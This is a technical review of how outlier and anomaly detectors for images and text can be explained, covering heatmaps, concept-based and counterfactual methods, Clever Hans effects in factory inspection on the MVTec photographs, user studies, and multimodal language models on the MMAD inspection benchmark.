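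The method detects outliers well. The table shows its results for one type of network on three collections of small photographs. The threshold lets 95% of familiar pictures pass, and any outlier that also passes counts as missed.

| Classes | AUROC, heatmap | AUROC, best other | Missed, heatmap (%) | Missed, best other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.965 | 0.923 | 15.4 | 36.5 |
| 100 | 0.867 | 0.842 | 52.7 | 67.8 |
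| 200 | 0.853 | 0.855 | 54.7 | 61.1 |

The comparison is biased towards the heatmap, because the decoder was trained on sample outliers and the five other methods were not. The researchers used one sample outlier for every five familiar pictures, and one of the two network designs did considerably worse with fewer than 10,000 sample outliers. For the 200-class task, the sample outliers were photographs of places, and one of the three test collections also consisted of scenes, so outliers of a kind not expected in training may be harder to catch.

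Hornauer and Belagiannis also brightened familiar pictures to see how the heatmaps would change. For a photograph of a horse at a brightness factor of 2.5, most of the heatmap lit up, but the horse's head stayed blank. This is more helpful than the all-over colour for a landscape, because a user could infer that the head is still recognisable and the rest is washed out. The researchers want the detector to reject such pictures because the relevant features are disappearing. But a brightly coloured heatmap does not show that the prediction is wrong, since the network Guérin and colleagues tested got most mildly brightened pictures right.

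### Concepts learned from the detector's behaviour

Choi and colleagues explain a rejection using concepts, such as "furry dog skin", instead of locations. Their method needs only a detector's scores, so it can explain the energy or Mahalanobis detector without changing it.

A concept here is a direction in the space of the network's features. The concept score measures how far the features of an image patch extend in that direction. For the concept (0.6, 0.8), a patch with the features (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and a patch with the features (4, −3) scores 0. The picture's score for that concept is the highest score of any of its patches, ignoring signs.

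To check whether a set of concepts is enough to explain the detector, the researchers discard everything else. A small network g tries to rebuild the original features from the concept scores alone, and the rest of the classifier and the detector then run on the rebuilt features. Detection completeness compares how well the detector works with and without this detour:

detection completeness = (AUROC with rebuilt features − 0.5) / (AUROC with original features − 0.5),

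using the best g that can be found. Subtracting 0.5 removes what guessing would achieve. If a detector's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.86 when it has only the concepts, its completeness is 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9. There is a matching measure for the classifier, which uses accuracy in place of the AUROC.

A set of concepts can be complete and still make a poor explanation if accepted and rejected pictures have similar scores. The second measure, concept separability, is therefore

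J = (μ_out − μ_in)ᵀ S⁻¹ (μ_out − μ_in),

where μ_in and μ_out are the average concept scores of the pictures that the detector accepts and rejects, and S describes how much the scores vary within each group. It has the same form as the squared Mahalanobis distance. With a single concept, S is the sum of the squared deviations from each group's average. Suppose three accepted pictures score 7, 8 and 9 and three rejected ones score 4, 5 and 6. The averages differ by 3 and S is 4, so J = 9 / 4 = 2.25. If the scores are 5, 8 and 11 for the accepted pictures and 2, 5 and 8 for the rejected ones, the averages are the same but S is 36 and J is only 0.25. The groups now overlap, and a user could not tell from a score of 6 which group a picture belongs to.

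The method learns the concepts and g together. It searches for directions that

- let the classifier still predict the right class from the rebuilt features,
- form coherent concepts that don't duplicate each other,
- keep the rebuilt features close to the original ones,
- keep the detector's score for each picture close to its original score, and
- give a high separability.

The condition on individual scores matters because completeness alone could mislead. Two detectors can have the same AUROC and disagree about many pictures.

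Choi and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that identifies 50 kinds of animal with 92% accuracy. They paired it with five detectors and used 30,000 photographs without any of those animals as sample outliers. They first used an earlier method to learn concepts for the classifier alone. These concepts reproduced the classifier almost perfectly, with a completeness of at least 0.977, but their completeness for the five detectors was only 0.67 to 0.77 when the outliers were photographs of places. The full method raised this to between 0.94 and 0.97. An explanation of the prediction can thus leave out much of what the detector uses, even though the classifier and detector work from the same features.

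When the researchers gave separability a very high weight, completeness fell and the concepts became less coherent. Few image patches then matched a concept well enough to illustrate it, so users could hardly have understood what the concept stood for.

### A collie that was a horse

In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels every picture "collie", and the energy detector accepts some and rejects others. The explanation is a bar chart of the concepts that matter most for this class. The chart also shows, next to each bar, the average score of correctly accepted collie pictures, which the researchers call the inlier profile. The two most important concepts are "furry dog skin" and "oval dog face". The method outputs only directions and the patches that match them, so these names are people's interpretations of the patches.

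The detector wrongly accepted one photograph from the collection of places because, as the chart shows, the photograph scored as high for "furry dog skin" as a typical collie. The picture did contain something like that, and the researchers call the mistake understandable. A sheepskin rug might be accepted for the same reason, or the detector might reject it because it has no face.

Another picture shows a horse. Horses are among the 50 animals, so by the dataset's labels the rejection was a false alarm. But the classifier had called the horse a collie, so the flag would have helped anyone relying on that answer. When the researchers compared the picture with the profile for horses, it also scored unusually on "round brown body" and "brown oval face of horse". They suggest adding more varied horses, such as black-and-white ones, to the training data, which is useful advice for a developer.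 They found that the classifier's mistakes were the most common reason for the detector's failures, so such cases are probably not rare.

For pictures classified as dolphins, one of the two key concepts is "wavy surface of the sea". The sea is not part of a dolphin, so a detector that relies on waves might reject a picture of a dolphin in a pool, although Choi and colleagues consider the concept in line with human intuition. Exposing such irrelevant features may be one of the best uses of a concept explanation.

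The charts show a user five concepts, but the reported completeness applies to the full set of about 100. The method also ranks concepts by their importance for a whole class rather than for the individual picture, using Shapley values that measure each concept's contribution to detection completeness. If the detector rejects a picture because of a concept that seldom matters for collies, the chart may omit that concept.

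### Detectors that use concepts from the start

One way to avoid a mismatch between detector and explanation is to compute the outlier score from the concepts. Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023), in *Contextualised Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pattern Identification*, do this with CODE, which learns four or six recurring patterns for each class. An object that the classifier calls a bird but that has no wings, tail or beak is then probably an outlier. For each pattern, CODE finds the best match anywhere in the picture, H, and converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1:

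C = sig((H − μ) / σ),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of H for training pictures of that class, and sig is an S-shaped function with the value 0.5 at zero. The explanation highlights each pattern whose confidence is above a threshold, for example 0.3, beside a training picture with the same pattern. The remaining patterns count as absent.

A user would easily understand "no beak found", but might take it too seriously. A confidence of 0.3 corresponds to a match 0.85 standard deviations below average. If the matches follow a bell curve, about a fifth of ordinary bird pictures fall below this for any one pattern, perhaps because the bird is facing away. The explanation covers only the predicted class to keep it short, while CODE's score includes the patterns of every class, weighted by the class's probability.

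SAID, a newer detector described in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026), uses many more concepts. It trains a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of a classifier. The autoencoder is a network that rewrites the layer's features as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each nonzero number is meant to stand for a single concept. SAID compares a picture's list with the average list for the predicted class, based on which concepts are active rather than how strong they are overall, and averages the similarity over the layers. With one modern network, its average AUROC for pictures of unfamiliar kinds was 0.924, against 0.894 for the best of seven other detectors, but it still missed 84% of the outliers in the hardest collection. With an older network design, it was only about as good as the best alternative.

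The language model GPT-5.5 named SAID's concepts by looking at the training pictures that activate each one most. The researchers then had it judge whether the most active concepts fitted a picture, using 200 familiar pictures, 200 of unfamiliar kinds and 200 altered ones. The concepts fitted the familiar pictures more often, and the gap was larger in later layers. An explanation could therefore show a user that the network's concept for a spider's web was active for a picture that has none. Since GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the labels, the test doesn't show whether people would agree with it. The lists of concepts are also less sparse than SAID's name suggests. For the newer network, 128 or 384 of the 2,048 numbers stay active in each layer, and the paper's examples show only a few of them.

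### How far a picture is from another class

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025) builds on counterfactual explanations. The method measures how far a picture's features would have to move for the classifier to choose a different class, and rejects the picture if that distance is short.

The method assumes that outliers lie nearer the decision boundaries, where the classifier switches from one class to another. Training pushes the pictures of each class away from these boundaries. A real collie has a long muzzle, four legs and fur, which together put it well inside the collie region, whereas the rug has only the fur. Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2025) explain in *STOOD-X methodology* that an outlier may share features with several classes but lacks the full set that any one of them requires. It therefore tends to lie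 between classes, where a small change would alter the prediction.

Liu and Qin had already built a detector on this assumption in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023). They noticed that the distance to the boundaries also grows as a picture's features move away from the average of the training data. An outlier far from that average can be as far from a boundary as an ordinary picture. They therefore divide one distance by the other, and Stoica and colleagues do the same. Their score is the average, over all classes y other than the predicted one, of

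‖CF(z, y) − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖,

where z stands for the picture's features, CF(z, y) for a nearby point that the classifier assigns to class y, and μ for the average features of the training data. Unlike most outlier scores, this one is low for unusual inputs.

A made-up example with two features shows when the assumption works. The first feature separates cats (positive values) from dogs (negative values), with the boundary at 0. The second doesn't help tell them apart. The training average is (0, 0).

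| Picture | Features | Distance to boundary | Distance to average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (4, 1) | 4.0 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| Unrelated, unusual in the second feature | (4, 8) | 4.0 | 8.9 | 0.45 |
| Unrelated, with very strong "cat" features | (9, 1) | 9.0 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| A cat and a dog together | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.45 |

The division correctly separates the first unrelated picture from the ordinary cat, although both are equally far from the boundary. But the other unrelated picture, an airplane that happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs, scores as even more familiar than the cat. Li and colleagues found real examples in a network trained on ImageNet, where whole classes of outlier lay far from the decision boundary and received confident predictions. The picture of a cat and a dog has the opposite problem, because it is ordinary but ambiguous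 and gets the same score as an outlier.

### Results that the boundary may not explain

Finding the exact boundary is slow for a large network, so Stoica and colleagues use training examples as a guide. Their simpler search, NNCE, takes the closest training example from the other class as the counterfactual. The other, NICE, starts from the picture's features and replaces some of their values with that example's until the class changes. The table compares the better of the two searches with Liu and Qin's faster estimate, averaged over four sets of outliers. For 200 classes, Stoica and colleagues tested only NNCE because of the running time.

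| Classes | AUROC, counterfactual distance | AUROC, faster estimate | Missed, counterfactual distance (%) | Missed, faster estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (NICE) | 0.935 | 0.932 | 25.8 | 23.8 |
| 100 (NNCE) | 0.971 | 0.820 | 13.8 | 51.4 |
| 200 (NNCE) | 0.926 | 0.902 | 33.6 | 35.0 |

The result for 100 classes stands out because every other detector did worse there than with ten classes. The researchers suspect that measuring the distance to more boundaries makes the score more accurate. They also attribute the method's success to measuring that distance more precisely, but their own comparison casts some doubt on this. NICE finds closer counterfactuals than NNCE, so it should measure the distance to the boundary more precisely. It did slightly better than NNCE with ten classes but worse with 100, where its AUROC was 0.953. Part of the method's success may come from where the training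 examples lie around a picture rather than from the boundary itself.

Results also varied widely around the average. With 200 classes, the method missed under 2% of the outliers in one collection and 74% in another, which was designed to be hard.

### Neighbours in place of a changed picture

Stoica and colleagues explain the rejection with rows of training pictures. One row contains the closest examples of the predicted class, and further rows contain the closest examples of other classes, sorted by distance. The method changes features inside the network, not pixels, so it doesn't produce an edited photograph, such as the rug with just enough added to make it a sheep.

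They demonstrate this with a network that learned only the handwritten digits 0 to 5. It classified an 8 as a 3. The closest 3s looked clearly different from the 8, and the network's features placed it even closer to some 2s. Since the 8 matched none of the examples, a user could conclude that it was something new. The network also mistook a 5 for a 0. The closest examples from other classes were 5s that looked like the input, so a user could see that it was a 5 in unusual handwriting and correct the answer. A score alone would not distinguish these two cases, which call for different responses. Digits are an easy case because everyone knows what an 8 looks like. Someone photographing a mole could not judge so easily whether it matches the examples. On the digit task, the detector missed 44% of the unfamiliar digits.

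These examples explain the prediction more than the flag, because they show which other class is close but not what change would make the detector accept the picture. In the cat-and-dog example, moving the features toward the other class would at first bring them even closer to the boundary and lower the score further. The features would have to move deeper into one of the classes to clear the flag.

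Sevillano-García and colleagues also show neighbours, but their detector, STOOD-X, uses distances to training pictures directly. It runs a statistical test to check whether the new picture is unusually far from its neighbours. The user then sees the closest training pictures, with the most important shared features highlighted, and decides whether the classifier should process the new picture anyway. Leaving this decision to the user seems sensible when many flags are false alarms.

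### What each explanation costs and how closely it follows the detector

| | Heatmap | Concepts of Choi and colleagues | Counterfactual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown to the user | Coloured regions | Scores for about five concepts | Similar training pictures |
| Sample outliers | At least 10,000 advisable | 30,000 in the tests | None |
| Extra work | Training a decoder | Learning concepts for each detector and naming them | Searching the training examples for every picture |
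| Relation to the outlier score | The score is an average over the heatmap | Separate account, with measured completeness | Distances to other classes form the score |

The concept method's need for sample outliers may be less of an obstacle than it looks. When Choi and colleagues replaced the 30,000 photographs with artificially altered training pictures, the completeness for the energy detector barely changed. Counterfactual distance has to be computed for each input, which took 8.7 milliseconds with 100 classes, compared with about half a millisecond for Liu and Qin's estimate on different hardware. Considering only the 25 most probable classes cut the time to 2.2 milliseconds and hardly affected the AUROC. The system also has to keep training pictures and show them to users, which a hospital may not be allowed to do with pictures of patients.

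The heatmap is the most faithful of the three in a narrow sense, because the score is computed from the heatmap alone. But the user still doesn't know why the decoder coloured a region, so a faithful heatmap can be as opaque as the number it replaces. The neighbours are only partly faithful. With NNCE, the closest example of each other class supplies a distance for the score, but the examples of the predicted class don't affect the score, although users would probably look at them first. With NICE, the counterfactual is a combination of feature values that no training picture has, so the neighbours only approximate it.

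For someone deciding what to do with the rejected rug picture, the concepts and neighbours look more useful than the heatmap. "Fur like a collie's, but no dog's face" describes the problem, and a row of collies beside the rug makes it obvious. Neighbours should also make false alarms easy to dismiss, since an ordinary collie will look like the collies next to it. A heatmap of the same false alarm would still colour some regions, suggesting that something is wrong with them.

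### No tests with people

These are guesses, because none of the three papers tested its explanations on users. Choi and colleagues call a user study the ultimate test but think it would be harder for a detector than for a classifier. People have their own idea of what makes a collie and can compare it with an explanation of the prediction. To judge a rejection, they would need a sense of the whole range of pictures the classifier learned from, and a few examples can hardly give them that. Stoica and colleagues plan user studies as future work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested any of these explanation methods on people.

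The closest evidence comes from studies of explanations for predictions. In the blood-cell study by Wang and colleagues, highlighted regions mostly moved five experts' confidence in the right direction, but sometimes made them surer of a wrong answer. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) reports that only a handful of researchers had tested counterfactual explanations of images on people, one of them with 26 participants. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, a system that recognises sketches showed people similar sketches by other users. Another kind of explanation in the experiment helped people, but these comparisons did not bring the same benefits. Counterfactual distance may have the same problem, because its explanations also depend on people learning from similar pictures of other classes.

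## Factory inspection: a detector that is right for the wrong reason

Developers can also use an outlier explanation to judge the detector. Suppose a detector flags a scratched bottle, but the heatmap highlights the rim instead of the scratch. The flag is correct, but the detector may well miss the next scratch. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was reading the faces and gestures of the people around him. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes it as the use of unintended cues to solve a task. The classifier that recognised messages about atheism by their headers showed the same effect in ordinary prediction.

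Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, looked for the effect in detectors that inspect products. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, then tested how slight changes to the pictures affect such detectors. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the later study in 2025.

### The MVTec photographs

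Both studies use *MVTec AD* (Bergmann, Fauser and colleagues, 2019), a collection of 5,354 photographs from the software company MVTec. It covers ten kinds of object, such as bottles and toothbrushes, and five materials, such as wood and leather. The 3,629 training pictures show only flawless products, because factories make few defective ones and can't foresee every type of defect. Of the test pictures, 467 show flawless products and 1,258 show products with defects, of 73 types in all. The company's researchers made the defects by hand, took the photographs under controlled lighting, and marked the exact pixels of every defect. These marks let researchers check whether a heatmap highlights the right place.

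### Dividing an outlier score among pixels

The simplest detector in the 2020 study, kernel density estimation, compares a new picture x with every training picture x_j. It adds up the squared differences over all pixels to get a squared distance d_j, and calculates the outlier score

o(x) = −(1/γ) log Σ_j exp(−γ d_j).

This is a soft minimum. It is close to the smallest distance, but other nearby training pictures also have some influence, and that influence shrinks as the setting γ grows.

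Kauffmann, Müller and Montavon (2018), in *Towards Explaining Anomalies*, showed for a related detector that one can rewrite such a formula as a small neural network without changing the scores. One layer computes the distances and the next takes their soft minimum. The explanation then runs backwards through the layers, a technique called relevance propagation. In the 2020 version, it has two steps:

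1. Each training picture receives the share R_j = o(x) × exp(−γ d_j) / Σ_k exp(−γ d_k), so the closest pictures receive most of the score.
2. Each pixel receives part of every R_j, in proportion to its squared difference from that training picture.

In a small example with γ = 1, each picture has only two pixels. The training pictures are A = (0, 0) and B = (3, 0), and the new picture is (1, 2). The new picture's score is −log(e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁸) ≈ 4.95.

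| | From A | From B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 1 + 4 = 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 | |
| Share of the score | 4.72 | 0.23 | 4.95 |
| First pixel | 0.94 | 0.12 | 1.06 |
| Second pixel | 3.77 | 0.12 | 3.89 |

The second pixel rightly gets most of the score, because it was 0 in both training pictures. The first pixel gets a fifth of the score, even though its value of 1 lies between the training values of 0 and 3. The explanation is faithful, because the detector does count that harmless difference. In a picture with 50,000 pixels, many such differences can together outweigh a small defect.

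### Good scores, wrong places

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues compared this density detector with two others. One was an autoencoder, trained only on flawless products, which compresses a picture and rebuilds it. Its score is the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt picture. The other was a deep one-class detector, which measures distance in the features of a network trained to classify photographs. The average AUROC over the 15 MVTec categories was 0.64 for the density detector, 0.63 for the autoencoder and 0.88 for the deep detector.

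To measure whether a detector focuses on the defect, the researchers compared its heatmap with the marked pixels using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two match apart from overall strength and 0 if they don't overlap. They subtracted this overlap from the AUROC to get a "Clever Hans score". The table shows some of the highest scores and the overlap each implies.

| Detector and product | AUROC | Overlap | Clever Hans score |
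|---|---|---|---|
| Density, wood | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder, bottle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Deep, toothbrush | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Deep, screw | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| Deep, zipper | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

In the example pictures, the density detector responded mostly to the stripes in the wood and hardly at all to the small holes. The autoencoder flagged a bottle with a large contamination in the middle because of fine details near its edge. For a zipper that had come open, the deep detector responded mainly to the border between the fabric and the white background.

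The researchers blame the design of the detectors more than the training data. When pictures have many pixels, a new picture is about equally far from every training picture, and the density score becomes roughly the squared distance from the average picture. Wood grain differs from the average in every plank, so it always adds to the score. The autoencoder may rebuild a big stain more easily than a flawless bottle's fine details. The deep detector's network suppresses some differences that could reveal a defect, much as a network trained on cats and trucks had no features for telling cats from dogs. If this is right, collecting more pictures of flawless products won't solve the problem.

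The example pictures are more convincing than the Clever Hans score. Suppose a defect covers 100 pixels. A heatmap spread evenly over 25 of them has an overlap of 0.5, and so does a heatmap spread evenly over all 100 and another 300 background pixels. If both detectors have an AUROC of 0.95, both get a Clever Hans score of 0.45, even though the first looks only at the defect. The score can also be high for a detector that performs poorly. The density detector's third-highest score was for zippers, where its AUROC was only 0.61.

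### Sharper preparation, more missed defects

The 2024 study tested D2Neighbors, which is closely related to the density detector and also uses a soft minimum of squared distances as its score. Kauffmann and colleagues selected the five categories in which it did best: bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The pixel heatmaps looked mostly right, with the strongest colours on the real defect, though some of the score came from the background.

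The researchers added a step that converts the picture into patterns of coarser and finer detail and back, to find out what the background contributed. This step doesn't change the score, but it lets them divide the score among levels of detail as well as pixels. The real defects appeared mostly at medium levels. At the finest level, the detector responded to features such as printing on capsules, specks on pills and single toothbrush hairs, which are rarely defects.

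The researchers tested this by changing how they shrank new pictures to 224 by 224 pixels. They replaced a crude method, which leaves pictures grainy, with one that smooths the transitions between pixels, as might happen if a factory updated its software. The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though the pictures were cleaner.

This example uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. In a greyscale picture, a scratch covers 100 pixels and differs from the closest training picture by 0.5 at each, which adds 100 × 0.5² = 25 to the score. Grain makes the other 50,000 pixels differ by about 0.03, which adds 45. A flawless product therefore scores 45 and a scratched one 70, and a threshold of 60 separates them. If the new pictures have no grain but the training pictures do, the background's contribution roughly halves, to 22.5. The scratched product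 then scores 47.5 and passes.

In this example, a new threshold of 35 would separate the two products again. The threshold may also have been part of the real detector's problem. The researchers measured the results at a threshold and did not report an AUROC, which would have shown whether defective products still ranked above flawless ones. They argue that readjusting the threshold after every change is hard to sustain and that repairing the detector is better.

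### Blurring the pictures

Blurring every picture slightly before it reaches the detector, in both training and use, fixes this. The blur removes the finest detail, so the detector can't rely on it. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine the share of defects found with the share of flags that are correct. PatchCore is a more advanced detector that uses a network's features to compare small patches of a picture with patches from flawless products.

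| Detector | Old resizing | New resizing | Old, with blur | New, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| D2Neighbors, absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| D2Neighbors, fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The second and third rows support the researchers' explanation of the fault. The version that adds up absolute differences gives many small deviations more weight than squaring does, and its performance dropped most with the new resizing. The version that uses fourth powers gives small deviations almost no weight, and its performance dropped less. PatchCore's largest drop was on toothbrushes, where its F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.64. With blur, the score reached 0.98.

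But a detector could come close to an F1 score of 0.92 by flagging every product, because most of the test pictures show defects. With the dataset's own mix of test pictures, this would give an average F1 score of 0.88 in these five categories, and 0.92 for pills, the same as D2Neighbors. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that D2Neighbors flagged about half of the flawless products. On capsules, the density detector from the 2020 study had an AUROC of just 0.56. So "right for the wrong reason" describes PatchCore better than D2Neighbors, which was often wrong.

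The blur fixed the fault the researchers had created, but they tested no other change, such as different lighting or a new camera. They also don't give the share of defects missed after the repair. Blurring could hide a hairline crack, which is also fine detail, although this didn't show up in the five categories. A good test of the repair would be the second collection MVTec has since released. It has more than 8,000 pictures of eight new inspection tasks, and the test lighting may differ from the training lighting.

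The 2020 study proposed putting the three detectors' scores on a common scale and averaging them, in the hope that their weaknesses would cancel out. The average had a lower Clever Hans score than the deep detector but also a lower AUROC. The researchers rank it first when both measures count. That ranking is generous, because the Clever Hans score automatically falls when the AUROC does, and they did not test whether the combination works better on changed pictures.

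### Did the explanation find the fault?

The researchers learned from the explanation which change to try and what to remove, neither of which ordinary test scores had revealed. This is good evidence that explanations can expose an unsuitable detector, but weaker evidence that they are needed, because an engineer who routinely tried the detector on resized, darkened and blurred pictures would have found the same fault without a heatmap. The team also had a head start, because in 2018 Kauffmann and colleagues had already noticed that the method was sensitive to resizing artefacts and had smoothed their pictures when resizing them.

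They could also compare the heatmaps with defects that had already been marked. A factory that starts making a new product has no such marks. An engineer there could still notice a heatmap that highlights the table under the product, but would find a problem like the grain harder to recognise, because it was spread thinly over heatmaps whose strongest colours were in the right place.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on misleading signals planted in the data, then checked whether three types of explanation would reveal these signals to somebody who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially for signals that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a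 misleading signal when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, however, that some explanations may reveal unknown signals.

The false indications are less of a worry for D2Neighbors, because its score is a simple function of pixel differences and can be divided among the pixels almost exactly. They matter more for the deep detector, where the explanation has to pass through many layers and depends on approximations at each. Different heatmap methods can give very different pictures of the same decision by such a network.

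### Would inspectors notice?

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heatmaps with 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. Each worker judged 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with the help of an AI's quality score. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect. Workers with heatmaps found 93% of the defects, against 82% for the others, and took no longer. They also overruled 97% of the AI's wrong predictions, against 86% for the others.

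This result is much better than those from the studies of SHAP in alert review, perhaps because a worker can check a highlighted spot on a circuit board at a glance. But the AI's reported accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, so the last comparison is based on very few pictures. In a parallel experiment with 113 radiologists, heatmaps improved overall accuracy, but radiologists who saw them overruled wrong predictions slightly less often than those who didn't (51% against 58%). Neither experiment tested flags that were correct but came with a wrong reason.

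*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) did include such flags. Participants inspected pictures of chocolate moulds for faulty bars. A simulated AI reported whether it had found a fault, and in half of the experiment a box also marked where. In some pictures, the AI correctly reported a fault, but the box marked an intact bar.

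The boxes made people faster, and they helped when they marked the real fault. When they marked the wrong place, people made more mistakes than with no box. Eye tracking showed that people then spent less time searching the rest of the mould and looked at the real fault less often, though individuals differed a lot. An inspector who sees a box around a perfect piece of chocolate may reasonably take the flag for a false alarm and let the mould through, even though the detector was right to flag it.

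Müller and colleagues placed the boxes by hand and asked about the chocolate, not the AI. There appears to be no published experiment in which inspectors were asked whether seeing a detector's heatmaps for many products made them doubt the detector.

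## Explanations in words: unusual text and described defects

A heatmap only shows an inspector where to look, but an explanation in words can name the fault, such as "the rim is chipped". Words are also the obvious choice when the unusual inputs are texts, because nobody can take in hundreds of documents at a glance.

*DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool for developers checking whether a text model suits a new collection of documents. It cites Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from web searches, as an example of what can go wrong. Google Flu Trends missed the peak of the 2013 season by 140%, partly because people's search habits had changed.

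### Groups, keywords and highlights

DeepLens flags a text x when the classifier is unsure about it. The outlier score is

s(x) = 1 − max_k C(y = k | x),

where C(y = k | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 0.3. The developer can move the threshold with a slider and watch the number of flagged texts change. Like other detectors based on confidence, this one can miss unfamiliar texts and flag ordinary ones.

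The tool then compresses the classifier's internal features for each text to 128 numbers and groups texts with similar numbers. It tries different numbers of groups, up to 200, and keeps the one that separates the texts best. For each group, the developer sees the ten most frequent words, leaving out words such as "the". The tool also highlights important words in single texts, so that a developer can compare a flagged text with an ordinary one without reading either in full.

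In the paper's example, a developer has trained a classifier to distinguish texts about information technology from texts about basic science. One group of flagged texts has the keywords "players", "game" and "team", so the new collection evidently contains sports articles, which were not in the classifier's training data.

The outlier score depends only on the highest probability, while the keywords come from word counts and the highlights come from a separate language model that was not trained for the developer's task. The keywords and highlights therefore show what a text is about but don't explain why the classifier was unsure. That is enough for finding missing topics, but it would not expose a classifier that relied on message headers.

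### What developers found with DeepLens

Song and colleagues tested DeepLens with 24 people, 20 of them graduate students. Each person spent 20 minutes on one collection with DeepLens and 20 minutes on another with a reduced version. The reduced version lacked the groups, keywords and highlights but kept the slider, the search and the lists of flagged and ordinary texts. The researchers had assembled the collections, so they knew which new kinds of text each contained. Six people tried each version on each task. The table gives the average number of new kinds that participants correctly identified.

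| Task | New kinds present | Reduced version | DeepLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of Wikipedia texts | 10 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Emotions in short texts | 4 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Fake news | 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Overall, people found an average of 3.54 kinds with DeepLens and 1.25 with the reduced version (p < 0.0001). They also named fewer wrong kinds with DeepLens, 0.52 against 1.64. About 87% of the kinds they named with DeepLens were correct, compared with 43% with the reduced version. They rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 7 with DeepLens and still at 5.0 with the reduced version, although more than half of their answers with it were wrong.

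The gain is large and appears in all four tasks, but the study can't show which display produced it. The groups probably produced most of the gain, since 23 of the 24 participants relied on them heavily. Only two people moved the slider and both put it back, so it contributed little.

The study also doesn't test the decision a developer actually faces, which is whether to use, retrain or discard the model. Every collection contained new kinds of text, so nobody could wrongly reject a suitable model. In a collection without new kinds of text, DeepLens would still group the false alarms and give them keywords, and a developer might mistake these groups for new topics.

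### Can a language model inspect products?

Multimodal language models accept pictures as well as text, so such a model could examine a picture of a product, decide whether the product is defective and describe the defect. *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark that most later work uses. The benchmark has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 pictures from four collections, including the MVTec photographs. The model normally also gets a picture of a flawless product for comparison.

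The seven types of question cover whether the product has a defect; the defect's type, location, appearance and likely effect; and what the product is and how it is built. An earlier language model, GPT-4V, generated the questions from pictures with the defects marked in red, and 26 reviewers spent more than 200 hours removing faulty ones.

For a human baseline, three researchers in anomaly detection served as experts and averaged 86.7%. Five other people averaged 78.7%, and guessing would give 28.6%. The baseline is rough because it uses only 177 examples and the experts were not factory inspectors.

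The best model in 2024, GPT-4o, averaged 74.9%. It recognised products better than the experts did (95.0% against 86.1%), but its accuracy in judging whether there was a defect was only 68.6%, compared with 95.2% for the experts and 50% for guessing. Other models strongly favoured one answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found only 31% of the defects, while a version of the open model LLaVA-1.5 found 99.8% of them by calling nearly everything defective.

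Some questions hardly require the picture. When the researchers hid the pictures from InternVL2-76B, the best open model they tested, its average score fell from 70.8% to 44.6%. But it still correctly answered 70.4% of the questions about a defect's effects, compared with 80.5% with the pictures. A convincing account of a scratch's possible effects is therefore weak evidence that the model detected a scratch.

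The benchmark also asks each question separately, and a question about a defect's type may state that there is one. A model can therefore classify a defect correctly in one answer and report no defect in another. *RobustMAD* (2026) objects more generally that multiple-choice questions are unlike the open-ended ones that come up in a factory.

### Scores in 2026

Several teams have since adapted smaller models to inspection. *AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a component that compares image features of the product with those of the flawless one before the language model runs. The model in *InspectorGPT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learned to write out such a comparison step by step. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (Yeh, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents Anomaly-LR, which processes the suspicious region internally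 before answering. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents EVAD, which leaves an existing model unchanged but makes it examine close-ups.

| Model and date of the result | Average (%) | Defect or not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts, 2024 | 86.7 | 95.2 |
| Other people, 2024 | 78.7 | 86.9 |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 74.9 | 68.6 |
| AD-Copilot, March 2026 | 82.3 | 74.0 |
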